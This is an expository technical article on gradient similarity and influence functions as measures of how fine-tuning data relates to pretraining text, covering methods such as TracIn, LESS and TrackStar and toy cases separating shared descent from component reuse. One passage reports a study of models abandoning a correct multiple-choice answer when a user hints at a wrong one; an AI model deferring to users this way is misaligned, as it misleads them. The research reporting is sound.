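# Gradient similarity between fine-tuning data and pretraining data as a measure of relatedness

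## What comparing gradients is meant to reveal

Gradient similarity measures how related two pieces of training data are for a particular neural network. It compares how each piece would change the network's weights if the network trained on it. For language models, the pair of most interest is a fine-tuning example and a pretraining document.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. In pretraining, developers start from random parameters and adjust them on a huge and varied body of text, including web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples of one kind, such as arithmetic problems or good answers to users' questions. Both stages adjust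 the parameters to lower a loss, a number that is small when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one per parameter, and moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

Most language models are stacks of layers, and the parameters in each layer belong mainly to two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons, processes each position separately. Researchers can sometimes work out what a single head or neuron does. When a fine-tuning example and a pretraining document have similar gradients, fine-tuning may be using a component that pretraining built, or one change to the parameters may merely happen to lower both losses. Most of the interest in gradient similarity comes from wanting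 to know which of these explanations is correct.

### One step and two losses

Write θ for all the parameters together, F for the loss on a fine-tuning example and P for the loss on a pretraining example. Let f and p be the two gradients, both taken at the same θ. One step of plain gradient descent on the fine-tuning example replaces θ with θ − ηf, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For any small displacement d, calculus gives P(θ + d) ≈ P(θ) + p · d. The dot is the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Putting −ηf in place of d gives

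P(θ − ηf) − P(θ) ≈ −η (f · p).

The inner product of the two gradients predicts how much a step on the fine-tuning example will change the loss on the pretraining document. It equals the length (norm) of f times the length of p times the cosine of the angle between them. If the lengths are 5 and 2, the cosine is 0.1 and η = 0.01, the inner product is 5 × 2 × 0.1 = 1 and the predicted change is a drop of 0.01. With a cosine of −0.1 the loss would rise by 0.01, and with perpendicular gradients it would not change, to first order. The formula is symmetric, so a step on the pretraining document with the same η would change the fine-tuning loss by the same amount.

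This holds only for small steps. It leaves out curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Influence functions, a related type of score, correct for curvature.

Cosine similarity divides the inner product by both lengths:

cos(f, p) = (f · p) / (‖f‖ ‖p‖).

The result runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. Ignoring length is reasonable because a gradient's length depends heavily on how badly the model currently predicts the text, and a raw inner product can put the same few badly predicted documents at the top of every list. But length also affects how much the loss changes. If the pretraining gradient in the example shrinks from 2 to 0.02, the cosine stays at 0.1, while the predicted drop in loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

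A cosine of 0.1 may look like nothing much. In a space with a billion dimensions, though, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of around 0.00003, so 0.1 is far from chance. (Real gradients are not random directions, and the proper baseline is the score of unrelated text, which is usually well above that.)

### Where the idea came from

The measure was first used to decide whether to take a training step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained networks on a sequence of tasks, where learning a new task tends to erase what the network learned from earlier ones. Their method stores a few examples from each earlier task. Before every update, it computes the gradient on each earlier task's stored examples and checks only the sign of its inner product with the gradient on the new example. A negative sign predicts, by the formula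 above, that the step will raise the loss on an earlier task. The method then replaces the new gradient with the nearest one that conflicts with no earlier task. On twenty tasks of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle, the network reached an average accuracy of 0.86, against 0.53 for the same network without the correction.

A year later, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) extended gradient comparison from predicting whether training on one task would hurt another to measuring how related the tasks are. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, they proposed using the cosine between the two tasks' gradients as the measure. They trained image classifiers on pairs of categories. Pairs of similar categories, such as Siberian husky and malamute, gave higher cosines than pairs of dissimilar ones, such as traffic light and rock python, whose cosines were mostly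 negative.

They also gave a one-parameter example in which the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, which point the same way, so the cosine is 1. At θ = 5 they are −10 and 10, so the cosine is −1, even though the tasks are the same. The cosine therefore measures how related two tasks are at one setting of the parameters, and Du and colleagues warned against drawing global conclusions from it. They added that a cosine of exactly 1 is uninformative for their purpose, because adding a perfectly aligned task amounts to raising the learning rate.

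Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, defined two task gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative, and removed the conflicting part of each. They hypothesized that conflict does damage mainly when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high, so they tracked size and curvature separately from direction. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found no sign that gradients of different samples were better aligned within a task than across tasks.

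Later papers apply the same check to language models. *PiKE* (2025) tracks gradient cosines between data sources during pretraining, and *GTA* (2025) looks for negative cosines between the gradients of a supervised loss and a reinforcement-learning loss. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) applies the first-order formula to new fine-tuning tasks and the text a model learned from earlier. The answer to the question about reuse depends on which components the gradients run through, although the decision whether to take a step does not.

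### Two readings of a high score

One reading is reuse: a component does the same job after fine-tuning as before it, and the fine-tuned behaviour depends on that component. The best argument for inferring reuse from a high score comes from how gradients arise inside a network. Take one weight matrix and, for simplicity, one token position. Activations a come in, and during training an error signal e comes back, which is the correction that the loss calls for in the matrix's output. The gradient for the matrix is the product of the two, so for a pair of examples the contribution of this matrix to the inner product is

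(a₁ · a₂) × (e₁ · e₂).

Two examples have similar gradients for a weight matrix only when their inputs to the matrix overlap and their gradients with respect to its output overlap too. A high score over the whole network sums many such overlaps, and the simplest explanation is that the network uses the same mechanisms to process both texts. Fine-tuning also starts from a network that already has many working mechanisms, and it usually changes the parameters only a little. Adjusting an existing mechanism should be easier than building a new one.

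The other reading is that the two sets of data share a descent direction, meaning that some change to the parameters lowers both losses, whether or not the data rely on the same components. The argument for this reading is that the derivation requires only a differentiable loss. For example, θ² and (θ − 10)² have no heads or neurons, but their gradients at θ = −20 have a cosine similarity of 1. Any positive score implies a shared descent direction, at least for a small enough step. It does not by itself show that the same components are reused, because the cosine sums over billions of entries, and small contributions scattered across the network can add up to a sizable score with no identifiable component behind them. Whether two sets of data use the same parameters is also a separate question from whether they move those parameters in the same direction. *Interpretability of Language Models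 via Task Spaces* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) measures the two separately for pairs of grammar tasks.

If a high score shows that fine-tuning reuses components learned in pretraining, it links a fine-tuned behaviour to the pretraining text that shaped those components. Someone who wants to change the behaviour then knows which text and which component to examine. But if the score shows only a shared descent direction, it predicts how a small training step will change a loss without identifying what the model relies on.

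### Establishing reuse without gradients

The claim that a model reuses components is causal, and researchers can test it by interfering with those components. The simplest way is ablation, in which they replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and check whether the behaviour persists.

Activation patching is more specific. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one place with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation contained the information that separates the two answers. To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and moves activations from one model into the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation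 patching locates where information takes effect while the model runs, which may not be where the altered weights are.

The standard example of a full test is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studies entity tracking. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on for seven boxes, and then has to complete "Box F contains the". The base model, Llama-7B, gets 66% right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, get 82%, although neither was trained on this task. A third, Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on user conversations, gets 67%.

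Prakash and colleagues first located a circuit in the base model, meaning a small set of connected components that carries out the task. It has 72 attention heads. They then took exactly those heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average. (They left the MLP layers alone, so the result concerns heads only.)

| Model | Full model | Only the base model's 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
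|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads score about zero. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit alone outperforms the whole base model, so fine-tuning improved the circuit as well as adding to it.

Some of the heads still do the same job after fine-tuning, which is to pass along the position of the right object in the list. Inserting their output from a prompt where the answer is the third object into a prompt where the answer is the first tends to make the model name the third object in the new prompt's list. This works in the base model and in all three fine-tuned ones.

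Finally, they moved activations between models. They took the output of the answer-fetching heads in Goat-7B or FLoat-7B and put it into Llama-7B, which raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This is strong evidence of reuse, and it meets both halves of the definition. They acknowledge that it covers only one task and three fine-tuned models. Circuits traced afresh in the two arithmetic models had 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more. The study compared components before and after fine-tuning, but did not measure gradient similarity between the arithmetic data and any pretraining text. It therefore shows that reuse happens, but not that a high similarity score would have revealed it.

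Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) complicated the earlier findings in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They objected that earlier studies chose tasks the base model could already do, so they studied arithmetic tasks that it initially does poorly. During fine-tuning, the connections between the circuit's components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves, which mostly stayed the same. An attention head that stays in the circuit while its inputs change may no longer have the same function.

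*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports that after a small model was trained on the worked reasoning of a stronger one, about two-thirds of the heads in its original circuit remained active and many new heads appeared. The causal evidence for the new heads is mixed. Switching off a handful of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, or about one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same operation raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. A head can also count as new simply because its importance crossed the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

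Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, attached the late layers of a fine-tuned model to the early layers of its base. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers favoured the fine-tuned answer about as much with the base model's early layers as with their own (3.43 against 3.28 in logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities). Across five instruction-tuned models, the average effect was only 0.76 with the base model's early layers, against 2.44 with their own. In those models, most of the late layers' effect depended on changes that fine-tuning had made to the early layers, which a patching study limited to the fine-tuned model would miss.

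The evidence for reuse that bears most directly on gradients comes from *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which studied why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the user hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the output they produce without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to bring out the behaviour in chat format. Eight heads already identified in another fine-tune of the same base model accounted for more than half of it. Yet copying the base model's query and output weights for the responsible heads back into a fine-tuned model barely changed the behaviour.

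The heads existed before fine-tuning and the behaviour relies on them, but the weights that fine-tuning changed to bring it out seem to be mostly elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues did not compare gradients. However, a gradient shows which parameters should change, and those in a component that already works may hardly need to. In a case like theirs, fine-tuning could reuse the heads even if the similarity score at those heads showed little sign of it.

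## How the score is computed in a large model

For a model with a billion parameters, a single gradient takes up about 4 GB. A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so nobody stores all their gradients in full. Most researchers also adjust the gradients before comparing them. Turning the simple cosine into a score that is practical to compute therefore involves several choices, and each can change which documents rank highest.

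### The checkpoint

Both gradients have to be computed at the same parameter values, but these values change throughout training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used several sets of values from the training run. Their method, TracIn, starts from an ideal quantity defined for a query, which is the example or output whose related training data one wants to find. For each training example, this quantity is the total reduction in the query's loss over all the steps that used that example. If every step uses a single example, the totals for all the training examples add up to exactly the reduction in the query's loss over the whole run.

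Replaying a long training run for every new query is impractical. TracIn therefore estimates each drop as η (f · p), where f is the gradient of the query and p that of the training example, and does so only at a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn = Σᵢ ηᵢ (fᵢ · pᵢ).

The score is a sum over checkpoints, using each checkpoint's own gradients and learning rate. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the first-order estimates for individual steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. Checkpoints taken while the loss was falling fast were the most useful. Late in training the loss flattens and the gradients shrink, and one checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*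 (2022) notes would be far too slow in practice. Garima and colleagues handle batches by giving each example its share of the batch's gradient.

The formula also works for an example the model never trained on. It then estimates what would have happened if the model had trained on that example at those checkpoints. Comparisons of fine-tuning data with pretraining data depend on this, because all of the base model's checkpoints come before fine-tuning.

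The stage of training affects the result a good deal. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied this without any query. They scored each pretraining example by how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current parameters and those at the end of the run. If d is the example's update at a checkpoint, r the displacement from there to the final parameters and s the displacement to the next checkpoint, the score is approximately

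2 (d · r) − d · s.

Here the score compares one pretraining example with the direction that the rest of training took. Nishida and colleagues applied it to 18 configurations from Pythia and PolyPythia, two suites of open models with 154 checkpoints per run. Texts about literature ranked relatively high early in training, and texts about science and technology rose later. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, for most of the first 70,000 steps, at most about 1% of examples moved the parameters away from their end point, but the share was 8–10% near the end, at step 143,000.

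The rankings also depend on the choice of end point. Measuring distance to the parameters at step 140,000 hardly changed them (their rank correlation with the originals was 0.997), but much earlier reference points gave markedly different rankings. With TracIn-style scores, using held-out text from one subject area as the query, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. A score from a single checkpoint, such as the finished base model, may not hold for the period when the model learned from the document.

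### The tokens and the parameters

A document's loss combines the losses on its tokens, and methods differ in which tokens they count. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, choose fine-tuning examples for a target task by averaging the loss over the answer tokens and leaving out the instruction. To trace a model's factual answers back to its pretraining text, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, sum the loss over all tokens of a pretraining passage but count only the answer tokens for the query.

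A raw inner product favors examples with large gradients. Averaging over tokens gives short answers the largest gradients, because the token gradients in a long answer partly cancel. Summing instead gives long passages the largest gradients, so they fill the top of the ranking whether or not they are relevant.

Chang and colleagues compute gradients for all parameters except the token embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Xia and colleagues use LoRA, which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each one. For Llama-2-7B, the LoRA gradient is less than 2% of the size of the model. By the chain rule, the gradient for each small matrix is the gradient for the original weight matrix multiplied by the other small matrix, so it contains only part of the information about how an example would change the original weights.

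### Rescaling for the optimizer

Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each parameter by about −η m/√v, where η is the learning rate. A parameter whose gradients are usually large therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are usually small. The derivation of the inner product assumed a plain gradient step, so it predicts the effect of a different step from the one Adam takes.

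Xia and colleagues replace p with the update that Adam would make for the example. They leave the query's gradient unchanged, because the first-order formula multiplies that gradient by the actual change in the parameters. As a result, the score is no longer symmetric between the two examples. Computing the Adam update also requires values for m and v, which depend on earlier training, so they first fine-tune on a random 5% of the candidate data for four epochs (passes through the data). This warm-up also supplies the checkpoints.

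Chang and colleagues divide both gradients by √V, where V is the optimizer's stored estimate of the squared gradient for each parameter. The product of the two gradients then contains 1/V, which crudely corrects for curvature in each parameter separately.

### Compressing the gradient

Random projection shortens a gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. Each entry of the shortened gradient is a random mixture of all the original entries. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this approximately preserves inner products. The error in a cosine is about 1/√k, where k is the number of dimensions kept. Xia and colleagues keep 8,192, so their error is about 0.011, and a true cosine of 0.1 will usually come out between 0.08 and 0.12.

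That is accurate enough to separate related from unrelated examples, but not to rank two documents whose cosines differ by 0.005. In a long list, the top-ranked documents also tend to be ones whose scores were raised by error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score among 365 million documents whose true cosine with the query is zero would be about 0.06.

A full projection matrix for a billion-parameter model would be far too large to store. Chang and colleagues instead keep each gradient in its original matrix form and multiply it by one small random matrix on the left and another on the right. They divide an 8-billion-parameter model into 16 blocks and reduce each block's gradient to a 64 × 64 matrix, which leaves 65,536 numbers per passage. The compressed gradients for the 365 million passages in their pretraining corpus still took up 87 terabytes.

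The alternative is to keep only the gradients of a few well-chosen layers. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared the two approaches on a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 988 of its fine-tuning examples. They had another model paraphrase each example, then checked whether the paraphrase's gradient was closer to the original's than to those of four similarly worded examples. A score that fails this test is unlikely to detect subtler relations, but passing it proves little because a paraphrase has much in common with its original.

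The full gradient found the original 99.3% of the time. In a harder version of the task, the fine-tuned model was given the paraphrased prompt and wrote its own answer. Accuracy fell to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The gradient of the loss averages to exactly zero over answers sampled from the model itself, so the gradient of any one sampled answer may be mostly noise, which could explain the drop.

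They also built a subset of weight matrices greedily, adding whichever one improved accuracy most at each step. A subset with less than 5% of the parameters reached 99.8% accuracy on paraphrases, and the best subset reached about 36% on the model's own answers. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly on the paraphrases, so it had the same weaknesses. Selection took about 4 hours of computation, while the projections took more than 900 (or at least 300 if the gradients could have been stored). But they chose the subset for its accuracy on this same task, so the results overstate how good it is, and they tested one model, only on fine-tuning data. The result does show that a few layers can carry a useful signal that noise from the other layers hides in the full gradient.

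### Correcting for curvature

Suppose a model has two parameters and two examples have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). The inner product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each gradient has a squared length of 101, so the cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, which makes the examples almost identical by the plain measure.

Now suppose the loss, averaged over the training data, has curvature 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Rescaling each gradient by the inverse square root of the curvature divides the first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The gradients become (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The original gradients agreed only along the first axis, where the loss curves so sharply that training cannot move far without raising it again.

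Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. A single small step on one example, with a learning rate of 0.001, lowers the loss on the other by about 0.099. The corrected score measures the effect that remains once training has settled at a new minimum.

The influence function makes this precise. Suppose training has reached parameters that minimize the average loss over n examples, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records the curvature in every direction. Give one training example a little extra weight ε. The minimum shifts until the total gradient is zero again, and differentiating that condition gives a shift of −H⁻¹p per unit of weight. The query's loss therefore changes at the rate −fᵀH⁻¹p. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so removal raises the query's loss by about

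(1/n) fᵀH⁻¹p.

The sign of the score differs between papers because some report the effect of adding weight to an example and others report the effect of removing it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought influence functions to deep learning, reports the effect of adding weight, so a helpful example gets a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removal and drops the factor 1/n, so a helpful example gets a positive score. In the two-parameter example, the influence is 10 × 10/100 − 1 × 1/1 = 0 under either convention.

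### What influence functions assume

The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a minimum and that H is invertible, with positive curvature in every direction. Large networks usually meet neither condition. Developers stop training before the loss has converged, and in many directions the loss is flat or curves downwards. The usual fix is to replace H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, then apply damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

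Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, showed that the repaired formula can be a poor guide to what retraining without the example would do. It comes closer to what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function measures how the query's loss changes when, starting from the current model, one example's weight is changed, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving its parameters. Grosse and colleagues (2023), who first applied influence functions to large language models, checked their scores against this function but left open whether it is a useful measure of influence, as Hinterleitner and colleagues note.

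Retraining without one example is an imperfect standard. Garima and colleagues pointed out that if the corpus contains two copies of a document, removing either one may change nothing even though the pair matters a lot. The outcome also varies with the random choices in each training run.

### Approximating the curvature

H has one row and one column per parameter, so for a large model it is too large to store or invert. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each weight matrix separately and uses the fact that its gradient is a product of activations a and an error signal e. It assumes that a and e vary independently and approximates the curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, A (the average of aaᵀ) and E (the average of eeᵀ). To compute E, it uses error signals from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the full curvature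 matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while A and E have about 17 million each.

For a pair of examples, the contribution of one weight matrix changes from (a₁ · a₂) × (e₁ · e₂) to

(a₁ᵀA⁻¹a₂) × (e₁ᵀE⁻¹e₂),

leaving out the damping. Activation patterns that nearly every text produces now count for little, and rare ones that two examples share count for more.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each of them afresh, which takes another pass through the data. The correction may not be worth the cost. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the same sentences with both methods, the rank correlation was at least 0.97. A seemingly minor detail of the computation mattered more. To save memory, some implementations approximate the query's gradient by a simpler matrix, and rankings computed that way had correlations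 of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. (This check used 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern.)

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, estimates curvature after compression. It rescales the compressed gradients by R^(−1/2), where R is built from the average product of each gradient with itself. This shrinks the directions in which many examples have large gradients. The queries all follow templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and after this rescaling, passages that resembled the template still filled the top of the ranking. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in an R computed from the queries, weighted so that about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions shrank further.

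This makes sense when the aim is to isolate one fact. It could backfire with fine-tuning data, because the skill all the examples share may be what someone wants to trace. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what to shrink is somewhat subjective.

### Normalizing, and adding up over a dataset

The last step for a single pair is to divide by the lengths. TrackStar's complete score is

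cos(G(f), G(p)), where G(g) = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V).

Here g is either gradient and P is the random projection. To test each correction, Chang and colleagues retrieved ten sentences per fact from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model for one step on each retrieved sentence and measured the average rise in the probability of the right answer.

| Corrections applied | Rise in probability |
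|---|---|
| None (inner product) | 0.35% |
| Normalization | 0.65% |
| Normalization and optimizer | 0.71% |
| Normalization and R from training data | 0.85% |
| Normalization, optimizer and R from training data | 0.87% |
| Normalization, optimizer and mixed R (TrackStar) | 0.90% |

Normalization gave the largest single gain. It mattered even more on the full pretraining corpus, where passages vary widely in length. There, adding it to the optimizer-scaled inner product raised the figure from 0.04% to 1.95%. Because the test measures the effect of a training step, it shows how well the score predicts shared descent but does not test for reuse.

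Normalization can favor very short texts, in which one name can determine the direction of the whole gradient. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the sources of factual answers, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attributed this to normalization.

One way to compare whole datasets is to add up the inner products of all pairs of examples, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) does for TracIn, but a few examples with very large gradients can dominate the total. The other common way is to average the gradients before taking the cosine. This gives much larger values than comparing single examples, so the two kinds of cosine are not comparable. Suppose 100 gradients of length about 1 share a component of length 0.1 and otherwise point in unrelated directions. A document whose gradient lies along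 the shared component has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them but 0.71 with their average, because averaging cancels most of the unrelated parts.

Xia and colleagues average in this way within each subtask of the target, such as one language or one type of reasoning problem. They score each candidate against every subtask by summing the cosines over the warm-up checkpoints, then keep its highest score. They selected the top 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples, and training on these often beat training on the whole set. Gradients from a small model could also be used to select data for a larger model or one from another family. LESS made optimizer-scaled, normalized gradient similarity a common way to choose fine-tuning data, but it compares fine-tuning examples only with each other, not with pretraining text.

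Later work supports some parts of the recipe better than others. The third row of the table is nearly the LESS score, but without its several checkpoints and Adam's average m. Optimizer scaling added only 0.06 points to the gain from normalization, and correcting for curvature added more. That comparison tested tracing facts to Wikipedia sentences, so it does not show that LESS chooses worse fine-tuning data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. No method did best on all three, as Nishida and colleagues report, and the results were sensitive to how each task was set up.

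## Why a high score fits both readings

Rescaling, compression and normalization change which documents rank highest, but the score is still an inner product, which is a sum over parameters. One can split the sum by layer, head or neuron to see which part of the network a score came from. This shows why people take a high score as a sign of reuse. It also reveals small examples in which two texts score highly without depending on the same mechanism, and others in which they depend on the same component but score zero or less.

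### Inside one layer

The rule that a weight matrix contributes the product of two overlaps follows from the chain rule. For one token, the matrix W turns the input a into the output z = Wa, and the error signal e is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Raising Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises zᵢ by aⱼ times that amount, and so changes the loss by eᵢaⱼ times that amount. The gradient for the whole matrix is the table of these derivatives,

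e aᵀ,

with eᵢaⱼ in row i and column j. For a second token, with input a′ and error signal e′, multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add up:

Σᵢⱼ (eᵢaⱼ)(e′ᵢa′ⱼ) = (e · e′)(a · a′).

The length of e aᵀ is the length of e times the length of a. Likewise, the cosine for the matrix is the cosine between the error signals times the cosine between the inputs. If both cosines are 0.5, the matrix's cosine is only 0.25, and if either is zero, the matrix contributes nothing.

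Two texts that use the same mechanism in the same way would have similar inputs and similar error signals, but so would many other pairs. Opposite inputs with opposite error signals also produce matching gradients, because a change that raises the output for one input lowers it for the opposite input.

Inputs are often similar, even for unrelated pieces of text. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, review evidence that the vectors inside language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, which gives them a high cosine similarity. Where that happens, a · a′ is positive for almost any pair of tokens, and the error signals determine the score.

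Similar error signals also arise easily near the output. At the output itself, the error signal is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gave that token a probability of 0.2 in each of two texts and spread the rest thinly over thousands of alternatives. If the next token was the same in both texts, e · e′ is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the cosine is close to 1, whereas if the next tokens differed, both values are close to 0. A recipe and a court judgment that both continue with "the" can therefore match well at the output layer, even if the earlier layers processed them very differently.

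A real example has many tokens, and its gradient for the matrix is the sum of one product e aᵀ per position. Comparing a 20-token answer with a 500-token document therefore involves 10,000 pairs of positions. A high total may come from a few positions where both texts require the same operation, or from thousands of small overlaps at commas and common words.

### Adding up the components

Now divide all the parameters into components, and let f_c and p_c be the parts of the fine-tuning and pretraining gradients that belong to component c. The inner product is the sum of the f_c · p_c, and dividing by the full lengths gives

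cos(f, p) = Σ_c w_c cos(f_c, p_c), where w_c = (‖f_c‖ / ‖f‖)(‖p_c‖ / ‖p‖).

The whole-model cosine is a weighted sum of the cosines of the individual components, with weights that add up to at most 1. A component gets a large weight only if it accounts for a large share of both gradients.

This can hide a match in the component of interest. Suppose one attention head accounts for a tenth of the length of each gradient, and the two gradients match closely there, with a cosine of 0.9. The head contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 to the overall cosine. If the rest of the network has a cosine of 0.1, it contributes about 0.099, and the total is 0.108. If the gradients didn't match in the head at all, the total would be 0.099. That difference is smaller than the error of about 0.011 from Xia and colleagues' random projection. Components can also cancel, since a strong positive match in one layer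 and a strong negative match in another may sum to zero.

A component's weight in the overall cosine does not measure how much a behaviour depends on that component, and it can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model consists of two consecutive weight matrices, with either nothing between them or a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If every entry of the first matrix is halved and every entry of the second is doubled, the network gives the same output for every input, but the gradient for the first matrix becomes twice as long and the gradient for the second becomes half as long. If the two matrices originally held equal shares of both the fine-tuning and pretraining gradients, with cosines of 0.8 and 0, the overall cosine was 0.4. After the change, the first matrix has a weight of 16/17 and the overall cosine is 0.75, although the model's predictions and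 mechanisms are the same. Exact curvature correction would remove this dependence on scaling, but plain cosine similarity does not.

### Four small cases

Suppose a model has three parameters, with a fine-tuning gradient of (3, 1, 0) and a pretraining gradient of (3, 0, 1). The inner product is 9 and each gradient has length √10, so the cosine similarity is 0.9, and all of it comes from the first parameter.

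Whether this is reuse depends on what that parameter does. It might set the strength of a head that copies names. If so, predicting both texts may require copying names, and the high score reflects a real shared mechanism. Or it might be a bias that makes commas slightly more likely, and both texts merely contain more commas than the model predicted. The computation specific to each text would then use the other two parameters, where the gradients do not overlap. The gradients are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires intervening on the first parameter.

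Two tasks can also rely on the same component and get the lowest possible score. Suppose a gain g, currently 1, multiplies the output of some head. The fine-tuning loss is ½(g − 1.2)² and the pretraining loss is ½(g − 0.8)². The gradients are −0.2 and 0.2, so the cosine is −1. Setting g to 0 switches the head off, which raises the fine-tuning loss from 0.02 to 0.72 and the pretraining loss from 0.02 to 0.32. Both tasks therefore rely on the head, and they differ only in the gain that minimizes their loss. Screening for reuse by high cosine would reject this pair first.

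If the fine-tuning loss is ½(g − 1)² instead, the head already does what the task requires. Its gradient is 0, so it adds nothing to the inner product with any document, but switching it off still raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. This is a serious problem when looking for reuse, because the clearest examples of reuse are components that fine-tuning can use unchanged.

The pretraining gradient is likely to have the same gap. By the end of pretraining, the model may be quite good at predicting the text that trained the head, and then that text's gradient through the head is small too. Dividing by the gradient's length does not help, because it scales up whatever gradient is left, which may run through quite different parts of the network. An earlier checkpoint, from when the head was forming, would give the text a larger gradient there, but the model may not yet use the head on the fine-tuning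 example at that point.

Finally, the gradients may agree at the start of fine-tuning while most of the later movement happens elsewhere. Let a model have two parameters, u and v, both starting at 0, with the fine-tuning loss

F = ½ · 100(u − 0.1)² + ½(v − 1)².

The gradient at the start is (−10, −1). If a pretraining document has the gradient (−1, 0), the cosine is 10/√101, or about 0.995. With a learning rate of 0.01, u reaches its best value in one step. After that only v moves, and it needs about 300 steps to cover 95% of its distance. Over the whole run the parameters move by (0.1, 1), and the cosine between that displacement and the direction that lowers the document's loss is about 0.1. Half of the fine-tuning loss came from v, and the document's gradient has no v component.

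A real network can contain all four situations at once, in different components, and the score reports only their sum.

### Why some pretraining text always matches

Pretraining adds a constraint of its own. At a minimum of the average pretraining loss, the average gradient over the corpus is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. The n individual gradients therefore add up to zero, and taking the inner product with any fine-tuning gradient f gives

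f · p₁ + f · p₂ + … + f · pₙ = f · (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) = 0.

The inner product averages zero across the pretraining documents for any fine-tuning data, even random letters. Unless every document scores zero, some will have positive scores and others negative ones. Finding pretraining documents with positive scores is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning builds on them.

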